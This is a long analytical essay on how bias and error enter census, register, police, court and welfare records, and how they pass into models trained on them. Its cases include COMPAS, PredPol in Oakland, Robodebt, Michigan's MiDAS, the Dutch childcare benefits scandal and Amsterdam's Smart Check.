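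The total was nearly perfect because large errors offset each other. The Bureau estimated that the census omitted 18.8 million people. It also estimated that the count included 7.2 million wrong entries, such as duplicates, and 10.9 million people whom the Bureau had added by statistical guesswork because it knew too little about them. The survey covered only people in ordinary housing, so it can't be used to check the count of prisoners.

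An undercount distorts any rate that uses the census as its denominator. Take a group of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 die in a year. The true death rate is 1 per cent. If the census finds only 95,000 of them but the death register is complete, the apparent rate is 1,000 / 95,000, or 1.05 per cent. In general, if a share u of the group is missing from the count, then

apparent rate = true rate / (1 − u).

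The 2020 census errors would make a Hispanic and a non-Hispanic White population with the same true rate appear to differ by 7 per cent, because the Hispanic denominator is too small and the non-Hispanic White one too large. This calculation assumes that the events are fully recorded under the same ethnic labels and that the analyst uses raw census counts. If the death register missed the same people as the census, the two errors would partly cancel.

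A 7 per cent gap is too small to explain most large differences between ethnic groups. But the error always runs in the same direction for a group the census undercounts. The group will look a little sicker, more violent or more dependent on benefits than it is in every table that uses the same denominator, and a model may train on many of those tables.

### Who can contest a count

A person refused a benefit can usually appeal, but someone the census missed or put in the wrong category has no comparable procedure, partly because the Bureau makes no decision about that person. The harm falls on groups and places, so most complaints come from governments. A Census Bureau (2026) rule that took effect in January is meant to make it easier for "governmental units" to challenge the Bureau's population estimates. Local governments can also review its address list before the count.

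Even an error that everyone acknowledges may stay in the official figures. After the 1990 census, the government declined to correct the count for a measured undercount of minorities, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand. The Census Bureau considered using statistical sampling to adjust the 2000 count, but a court decision blocked it, according to The Census Project's *Rule Change on Releasing Decennial Census Population Information* (2026). The errors found in the 2020 count did not move any seats in Congress.

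The public can comment on the residence rules, but the Census Bureau doesn't have to agree. Nearly all of the roughly 78,000 comments it received about prisoners before the 2020 census asked it to count them at home. In its final criteria, the Census Bureau (2018) kept counting them at the prison.

### The statisticians' reply

Statisticians have a good answer to much of this. Any count needs categories, and statisticians choose them for particular purposes and revise them when they work badly. The Census Bureau spent a decade researching race questions before OMB changed the standard, and said that its findings fit many of the changes (Census Bureau, 2024). The bureau also measures and publishes its own errors, which few police forces or benefits agencies do.

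The race categories also made it possible to find the unequal undercount. If the 2030 census has no race question, the Bureau will not be able to compare its count with a follow-up survey group by group in the same way. It could take race from other government files, but AAJC warns that those files often lack detailed groups and cover some communities poorly. Removing a category because it is crude can also remove evidence of unfair treatment.

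This reply is convincing about errors but less so about definitions. The Post-Enumeration Survey tests how well the Bureau followed its own residence rules, but matching records cannot show whether those rules are right. The reply is also weaker for older censuses. The National Academies note that undercounts were not as well studied before the Bureau began using such surveys, and the digitised historical records used to train a model will include many of those earlier counts. Error estimates also tend to be in separate reports, so a developer who downloads only the data will not have them.

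### When registers replace the form

A census built from registers doesn't depend on people filling in forms, but it inherits the assumptions of every office that supplies its data. Germany plans its first fully register-based census for 2031. The country has no central population register, so statisticians will merge the resident registers of individual municipalities. They will then search ten further registers for "signs of life", meaning contacts with other offices within the year before the census date.

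*The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (Schnell and Weiand, 2026) examines how well this might work and answers several of the six questions. The resident registers contain no household identifiers, so statisticians will have to construct the households. The draft law also appears to define residence as the last two German censuses did, as the place where a person would be registered if they obeyed the law. By that definition, a student who lives in Berlin but is still registered at her parents' address in Bavaria is a resident of Berlin, but the registers may offer no way to find that out.

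To test how well registers can be linked, Schnell and Weiand created an artificial population of about 80 million people with realistic names, birthplaces and families. They added typing errors, outdated addresses and missing second names, then matched the results with the software that the German statistical office uses. They repeated this under 1,458 combinations of conditions. False matches were rare, but missed matches were common. They expect that linking a register covering at least half the population without a common identification number would miss between 500,000 and a million matches, even with fairly clean data.

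Such a number would help a great deal. With a correct one in 90 per cent of records and other conditions favourable, the missed matches fell to between about 53,000 and 732,000, depending on how many errors the data contained and which details were available for matching. The worst case Schnell and Weiand reported was 4.9 million. The range is wide because hardly anyone has published error rates for German registers. They took their rates from a study of young people at school in Hamburg and multiplied them by 4, 8 or 16 to represent errors building up over time. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the problem is serious than of its exact size. A real pilot also suggests that the problem is serious. When officials tried to add tax numbers to the national weapons register, they could assign one to only about 90 per cent of people.

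As with the linked American census records, missed matches will affect some groups more than others. A worker who also draws a pension has several chances to be matched. Among the planned registers, only the one for family benefits covers children, so a single misspelt name could make a child appear to have left the country. Errors in names and birthplaces also differ between people born in Germany and people born abroad. More than 500 municipalities are already in court over the 2022 census, which still included a large household survey.

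Sweden has the identification numbers that Germany lacks, but its main difficulty is people who leave without telling the tax agency. Brown, Matechou and colleagues (2026) studied 721,854 foreign-born adults who had first arrived between 2003 and 2016 in *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size*. For each year, they knew whether each person appeared in any of ten registers, such as those for earnings, studies, unemployment and social support. They used a statistical model to infer from these patterns whether the person was in Sweden, abroad or dead. This is a more elaborate version of the matching logic behind the Post-Enumeration Survey.

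Immigrants who have left the country but remain on the register lower the apparent death rate, the opposite effect to an undercount. If 5,000 of 100,000 registered immigrants are abroad and 950 of the remaining 95,000 die, the death rate appears to be 0.95 per cent instead of 1 per cent, which makes immigrants look healthier than they are.

The register of family income caused particular trouble, because a man living abroad can appear in it if his wife in Sweden has a salary. Brown and colleagues estimated that, among people who appeared only in this register for one year, women had a 70 per cent probability of still being in Sweden and men had a 61 per cent probability. By the third year in a row, the probability was close to zero. These estimates were inferred from a model, and nobody checked where the people were.

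Several countries use a simpler rule that counts anyone who leaves a trace in at least one register as present. Brown and colleagues found that this kind of rule produces notably higher estimates of how many people have left than their own method. The traces mostly come from earning, studying, claiming support, moving house or having a child. A retired woman who lives on a foreign pension and does none of these things may not appear in any of the ten registers, in which case an office using the simple rule will conclude that she has left.

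## What court and police records assume

An arrest report or an eviction judgment, unlike a census entry, can lead to someone losing their liberty or home. Each stage of a case also produces a different kind of evidence, so anyone who trains a model on police and court records needs to know which stage an entry comes from.

### What each record shows

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
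|---|---|---|
| Stop | An officer stopped someone | Whether the officer had lawful grounds |
| Arrest | An officer took someone into custody on suspicion of an offence | Whether the person did it, and who else did the same |
| Charge | A prosecutor chose this accusation | Whether the evidence would hold up in court |
| Guilty plea | The defendant accepted conviction for this offence | What actually happened |
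| Conviction | A court recorded guilt, after a plea or a trial | Whether the finding was correct |
| Published opinion | A court resolved certain disputed points, for stated reasons | Everything the court did not need to decide |

Stops and arrests depend heavily on police strategy. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) reports that when New York police began to pursue minor offences, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Marijuana use in the city is very unlikely to have grown 21-fold in that time.

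Records from later stages of the criminal process leave out cases that ended earlier. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a tool that uses 95,000 California prison records. These records omit misdemeanour convictions, charges that ended without a conviction, and cases that ended without a prison sentence. If prosecutors dropped charges more readily for one group than for another, the records would not show it.

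Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, often in exchange for a lesser charge. If a man arrested for burglary pleads guilty to trespass, the record looks the same whether he did so because he only trespassed or because he would otherwise wait months in jail for a trial.

In civil court, a landlord wins an eviction case by default judgment if the tenant does not appear. *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70 per cent of tenants facing eviction in many large American cities do not come to court. A default judgment shows that the tenant was absent, which is weak evidence about who was in the right. Eviction data also often omit settlements in which the tenant agrees to leave, though a study of Massachusetts found that these are a major route to forced moves.

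### How opinions choose and state the facts

The published opinions in training corpora are an unrepresentative sample of court cases. American trial courts resolve most cases without publishing an opinion, and parties tend to settle when the outcome is obvious, so published opinions are mostly from appeals on contested points. Criminal opinions are even more skewed because American prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. In the criminal appeals a model trains on, most defendants have therefore already been convicted.

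These opinions also tend to present the winning side's version of the facts. When a convicted defendant argues that the evidence was too weak, an American appeal court has to read it in the light most favourable to the prosecution. Suppose a shopkeeper identified the defendant as the robber and two friends swore he was elsewhere. Since the jury convicted him, the opinion may state as fact that he entered the shop and took the money. Lawyers recognise this as a convention for deciding appeals, but the sentences look the same as statements of undisputed fact. Similarly, a judge who is asked to dismiss a civil claim at the outset must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so an opinion may describe misconduct that nobody proved.

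Prosecutors in Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders. Four trials ended in a conviction and a death sentence, and higher courts overturned all four. Mississippi's supreme court upheld the last conviction, but the US Supreme Court overturned it in 2019, citing a "relentless, determined effort to rid the jury of black individuals", as Shastri and colleagues recount. A corpus that includes the Mississippi ruling but not the later one will contain an account of the crime in which Flowers is the murderer, with no sign that his conviction was overturned.

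### The assumptions in a case file

Court and police records usually treat the state's account as the default. An officer writes the first version of events, and the defence has to argue against it. In Chicago, the US Justice Department found video and other evidence that contradicted officers' reports, and some of the inaccurate reports had led to false arrests and convictions. If such a case is appealed, the court's rule for reading the evidence again favours the officer's version.

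Another assumption is that responsibility is individual. A criminal charge names a person, an act and usually a state of mind. It has no field for a job lost the month before, or for a police decision to search one neighbourhood more than another. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to discrimination in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which required a defendant to prove purposeful racial bias in his own case and found evidence of a pattern across many cases insufficient.

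The law is inconsistent about whether a prior record predicts character. American rules of evidence generally stop prosecutors from using someone's old crimes to argue at trial that he is the sort of person who commits them, but at sentencing the same history can determine the punishment. Until voters narrowed California's "three strikes" law in 2012, a person with two serious or violent convictions could get a life sentence for almost any further felony.

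Judges also treat precedent as a reason to rule the same way again. This makes the law more predictable, but it can also give an old injustice more authority each time a court cites it. Developers face a further problem because the text of an opinion does not change when it stops being good law. The Caselaw Access Project ends in 2020, so it contains *Roe v. Wade* but not the 2022 decision that overruled it. Lawyers check how later courts treated a case before they cite it, but a model that has only the text cannot.

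Partial changes are even harder to label. *McCleskey* remains federal law, but California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejected its reasoning and lets defendants use statistics from similar cases. The law has been slow to take effect in court. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a full hearing.

Court opinions also have virtues that arrest logs lack. Judges have to give reasons, and a dissenting judge can publish the best argument against a ruling alongside it. Opinions set out people's rights and correct official wrongdoing. In an opinion of almost 200 pages in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found that the city's police had used unconstitutional and racially biased practices for over a decade. A developer who removed all court text to avoid police assumptions would also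 remove that ruling. Direct tests are needed to find out whether a language model acting as a judge reproduces those assumptions or the criticism of them.

### When an arrest stands in for an offence

Many models use arrests as a proxy for offences, which causes trouble even if every arrest is accurate. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 10 per cent of each group commits an offence in a given year. The police catch 40 per cent of the offenders in group A and 20 per cent of those in group B.

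| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders arrested | 40 | 20 |
| Recorded offending rate | 4% | 2% |
| Offenders among people not arrested | 60 of 960 (6.3%) | 80 of 980 (8.2%) |

In general,

recorded rate = offending rate × detection rate.

A model trained on these arrests will learn that people in group A are twice as risky. It will also look accurate when its developer tests it on next year's arrests, because the same policing will have produced them. The last row of the table shows that a clean record is weaker evidence of innocence in group B. More arrest records would not help, so an auditor needs a source that does not depend on the police, such as a survey that asks people about their own behaviour.

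Real arrests resemble this example more closely for some crimes than for others. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, report that the evidence of unequal detection is strongest for drugs. In American surveys, white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal enforcement matters much less there. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) warns, however, that people who are equally likely to reoffend may not be equally likely to be rearrested, and that researchers had not established whether arrest was a reliable proxy even for violent offences.

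Detection could differ a great deal. According to FBI figures cited in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes.

### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac, examines what happens when police use police records to decide where to patrol. It compares drug crime records from Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, made by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

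They then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software to police forces. The algorithm divides a city into squares and estimates the crime rate in square n at time t as

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)).

Here μ_n is the square's background rate. The sum covers earlier crimes in the square, at times t_i, each of which raises the prediction by an amount that fades over time. The constants θ and ω set the size of the increase and how fast it fades. The formula does not include race, but it counts only crimes that the police recorded.

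For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would have sent officers to. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, though the survey showed similar drug use. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the squares it was already targeting.

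Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, that it uses crime reports instead of arrests, and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare it with a survey, and their data included reports that led to no arrest. About 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home.

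Reports from the public also have biases. A study Isaac cites found that 911 calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee fell by a net 22,200 after police officers there beat a man named Frank Jude.

The first simulation is good evidence that an algorithm without a race variable can reproduce racially uneven records. The second shows that a feedback loop follows if extra patrols find extra crime, but the 20 per cent figure was an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how strong the loop is in a real city. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether their software or human analysts chose the locations. That suggests the software did not worsen the disparity there, but it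 does not show that the analysts' choices were fair.

### Data from unlawful policing

The study of Oakland's uneven records did not depend on the police having broken the law. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined places where official investigations or court-monitored agreements had documented corrupt, biased or illegal policing. They found 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing systems during the same period. In nine of them, data from that period were available to train or inform the system.

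From 2012, Chicago police used versions of a "Strategic Subject List", which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Most of the variables came from arrest records, including arrests that never led to a conviction. By 2017 the list covered 398,684 people, and 56 per cent of the city's Black men under 30 had a score. According to an independent analysis, more than a third of those listed had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and almost 70 per cent of that group had a high risk score. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version and found that it did not reduce gun violence.

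For most of the nine jurisdictions, the study shows that tainted data were available but not that a system used them. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and blame it on the secrecy of police forces and vendors. They also doubt that leaving out the worst categories of data, as PredPol did with drug offences and traffic citations, solves the problem. The Los Angeles police wrongly recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and a filter on drug arrests would not catch those errors. There is no evidence on whether PredPol's system used those records.

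### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about arrest data began in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial tool from a company called Northpointe. It gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime, and courts use such scores in decisions about bail and sometimes sentencing. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 people, counting any score of 5 or more as "higher risk":

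| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe cited the fourth row in reply, arguing that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both races. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp similarly found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest whatever their race.

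Both sides had their numbers right, and Chouldechova showed why. Suppose a tool rates N people, of whom a share p will be rearrested. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. If PPV is the share of flags that are correct, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who will not be rearrested gives the false positive rate:

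FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV of 60 per cent and the same FNR of 40 per cent, but rearrest rates of 50 and 40 per cent, their false positive rates are 40 and 27 per cent. With these rearrest rates, the false positive rates can be equal only if the PPV or the FNR differs between the groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who are rearrested have the same average score in every group, and so do people who are not rearrested. All three can hold only if the scores predict rearrest perfectly or the groups have equal rearrest rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The result also applies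 to human judges who estimate risk.

The proofs don't settle which standard to give up. Chouldechova showed that courts could balance the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, though a "higher risk" label would then mean different things for different groups. If the label leads to jail, there is a good case for caring most about false positives, since these are people who lose their freedom without going on to be rearrested.

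### What researchers have found since

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mishandled screening dates when preparing its data, which inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error also affected the predictive values but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

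A deeper problem is that both sides were measuring rearrest rather than reoffending. In the example of groups A and B, the recorded rates differ only because the police detect more offences in one group. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the COMPAS disparities would disappear if the two races reoffended at the same rate. They assumed that an extra 12 per cent of the white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the rates equal. Under most assumptions about who those people were, the disparities grew.

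ProPublica's counts show why. If COMPAS had rated all the hidden white reoffenders low risk, the false negative rate for white defendants would rise from 48 to 60 per cent, widening the gap with the 28 per cent rate for Black defendants. If it had rated them all higher risk, the white false positive rate would fall from 23 to below 5 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody knows the true reoffending rates, and they assume that the police made no false arrests and missed no Black reoffenders. But auditors can use the same method, by varying the assumed amount of hidden offending and checking whether their conclusion still holds.

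*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that comparing people with similar arrest histories can make a tool look less biased than it is, because equal arrests need not mean equal offending. With the detection rates from the earlier example, two arrests would correspond to about five offences in group A and ten in group B. If a tool gave the same score to a person from each group with two arrests, it would look fair but overstate the group A person's risk relative to the group B person's.

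Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their data. They also dispute the common claim that making such a model fairer must make it less accurate and so endanger the public. Developers measure that accuracy against rearrests, and if rearrests are a biased measure of crime, a model that predicts them less accurately may be no worse at predicting crime.

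The second argument is sound but limited, because without a record of actual offences nobody can confirm that a fairer model predicts them better. The first argument needs more caution because ProPublica's data describe people whom COMPAS had already scored. A new model trained on this data is only a stand-in for Northpointe's own model, whose training data the company has not published.

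## What benefits and child welfare records assume

A benefits office opens a file when someone asks for help, and its eligibility rules determine what clerks enter in it, such as a household size, a fortnight's income or a tick for a missed appointment. Several governments have used such entries to flag suspected fraud automatically, and the inquiries that followed are good evidence of the assumptions behind the entries.

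### How eligibility rules become data

Welfare systems have long separated people they consider deserving from people they suspect of choosing not to work. England's poor laws distinguished the "impotent" poor from the "able-bodied". Modern programmes generally pay pensioners once they have proved their age, while unemployed people have to keep proving that they are looking for a job. A jobseeker's file can therefore contain missed appointments, warnings and penalties. Pensioners have no such rules to break, so a model trained on both kinds of file could wrongly learn that unemployed people are more likely to break rules.

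Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), contrasted two attitudes to welfare. One accepts that many citizens will need income support at some time in their lives, and the other treats claimants as a burden on the taxpayer.

Means-tested benefits, which depend on a claimant's income and savings, usually treat a couple's money as shared. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Albine Grumböck, a divorced Dutch mother of three on welfare in 1984. A neighbour who worked at the local welfare office secretly noted the visits of a male friend, who in theory could have been giving her money, and the office cut off her benefits. She went to court and won. The same assumption can also hide need. If a well-paid husband gives his wife nothing, her file still shows a comfortable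 household income.

A missed deadline usually enters the record as non-compliance, just as a clerk records a missed appointment as "failed to attend", even if the claimant was in hospital or the office sent its letter to an old address.

People who never apply for benefits don't appear in benefits records, even if they are entitled to help. Hans de Zwart, a Dutch digital rights advocate, asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find them instead of one to find suspicious applicants. That algorithm would need other data, such as tax records. Wealthier people are also mostly absent from these records because they can pay privately for a therapist or drug treatment, while a poorer family with the same problem may leave an entry at every office it visits.

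### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that claimants had to report their income every fortnight, but the scheme checked their reports against annual tax data. It averaged the year's earnings across the fortnights and assumed that a person had earned that amount in each one.

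Suppose a student earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She reports this correctly and receives benefits only for the fortnights without earnings. Her total for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight and turns all 13 correct payments into debts.

The size of the debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as income rises. If B(x) is the benefit due on a fortnightly income of x, she appears to owe

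13 × [B(0) − B(1,000)].

If a simplified benefit of A$500 falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, B(0) is A$500 and B(1,000) is A$50. She therefore gets a bill for A$5,850 after the year, although she made no mistake.

Robodebt's income averaging would produce no false debt for someone with the same wage all year, so it went wrong mainly for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, summarises its author's expert report for the Royal Commission. The report singled out students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

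Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and said that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Tribunals had rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the government continued the scheme until 2019, the year the Federal Court found the method unlawful.

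A developer who used these debts as examples of overpayment would teach a model that irregular work is a sign of overclaiming. Checking the tax data for errors would not reveal the problem, since the annual totals could all be correct.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan used averaging to accuse people of fraud. Its computer system for unemployment insurance, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later went back over its findings in stages:

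| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first batch (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, final total (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then handled by staff (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 per cent error rate comes from the first batch. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for that batch. The other two rows are from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and together they imply that the state reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed. Involving staff helped, but staff still approved thousands of accusations that the state later withdrew.

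The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, many of the overpayments were real and the mistake was in judging motive. A developer could keep those records as examples of overpayment but should not use them as examples of dishonesty.

The agency's explanation is less convincing for cases that depended on averaged wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals, 72 per cent of which involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. The agency had used the average to conclude that people were working in weeks when they reported no wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Unless an employer supplied weekly figures, the agency had no good evidence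 of whether someone had worked in a given week.

Few of the accused contested the findings within the 30 days allowed, after which the state could take up to four times the alleged amount from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's auditor found many had never received a notice, and that only 8 per cent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. The lack of an appeal in these files is therefore very weak evidence of guilt.

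### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits in advance and works out the final entitlement later. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to choose applications for checking. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined this model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Tax office staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it used a few dozen indicators to give each new application a risk score between 0 and 1. Civil servants checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but could not see what had raised the score.

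One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being a foreigner raised the score, though not enough on its own to make it high. The tax office had a legitimate reason to know an applicant's nationality, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. However, the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it treated every foreigner as a greater risk, including those who lived there lawfully. The regulator found this discriminatory. It also found that the model did not use dual nationality, which press accounts often mention, and counted dual nationals as Dutch. The tax office did, however, store dual nationality unlawfully.

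The tax office removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The office said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications. This suggests that part of the "risk" of being foreign came from difficulty with the form, which the office could fix, rather than from dishonesty.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the office suspended payments to parents the model selected, and could demand back everything they had received over a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare costs. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

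Officials recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default for any parent labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000, without checking whether it was true. This second label barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Who received it depended heavily on income, because the state reimbursed up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for poor families and 33.3 per cent for rich ones. If a poor family and a rich family each spent €8,000 on childcare, made the same mistake and had to repay the whole benefit, the poor family would owe €7,680 and get the label, while the rich family would owe €2,664 and avoid it. A model trained on this label would therefore predict bad intent more often for poor families.

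### A fraud label marks who was investigated

The tax office also kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, called FSV. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that for a time staff in two of its departments routinely ticked the "fraud" box before any investigation had established fraud. Some departments did not enter the results of investigations, so suspicions stayed on file even after colleagues had disproved them. One department also added taxpayers to the list en masse because the office had selected their returns for a manual check.

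The benefits department, by contrast, added only reports that merited investigation and recorded how they turned out. The same entry could therefore mean an untested tip in one part of the database and a resolved case in another. A developer who merged these parts would need the departments' working instructions to tell the untested tips from the resolved cases.

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the list covered more than 270,000 people and businesses, and officials consulted it when they built risk models. By the time the regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million in April 2022, about 200,000 of those listed had received a letter about the list, but only about 100,000 had learned why they were on it. In some cases the tax office did not know the reason either.

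As with arrests, people whom nobody investigates cannot receive the label. A model trained on the label learns whom investigators suspected in the past, which can start a feedback loop like the one in the Oakland simulation. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking for the results of checks on randomly chosen cases, if the office ever made any.

Reading an algorithm's categories before using it can also expose problems. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a welfare fraud algorithm, which Rotterdam has stopped using, that scored people on variables such as their mental health history, relationships and languages. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have found its bias against migrant mothers before using it, by examining its categories and their origins in Dutch welfare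 history. This is plausible for a variable such as language, but reading the categories cannot show how much a variable will change people's scores.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model was meant to help the city choose which welfare applications to investigate, so that it could investigate fewer of them and find problems in a higher share. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city consulted outside experts and gave journalists the code. A council of claimants and their advocates wanted the experiment stopped, and pointed out that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

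The training data were about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of claimants. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

It defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group. The original model wrongly flagged 17.68 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 per cent of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones.

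To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, this made the results for the two groups almost equal. Officials then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot in mid-2023.

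| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch (17.68% against 13.70%) | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants.

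Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than in real life. That would explain the excess flags but not why they fell on different groups. Chance could also be part of the explanation, since there were fewer than 1,600 applications to divide by sex and nationality.

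By a different measure of fairness, even the original model treated Dutch applicants worse, because 39.6 per cent of its flags on them were wrong, against 33.3 per cent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. The two measures can conflict, as in the COMPAS dispute, because the groups had different shares of cases labelled worth investigating. The published error rates imply that these shares were about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants. Reweighting changes how much each label counts in training, but it cannot show whether the investigators labelled the cases correctly.

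After dropping the model, the city went back to caseworkers whose own decisions it had found to be biased, so the system was still not fair. Public documentation may also not be updated to reflect such findings. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

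### Elsewhere in Europe

In May 2026, the Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism called for a halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) sets out scientific and legal arguments for challenging such profiling in court.

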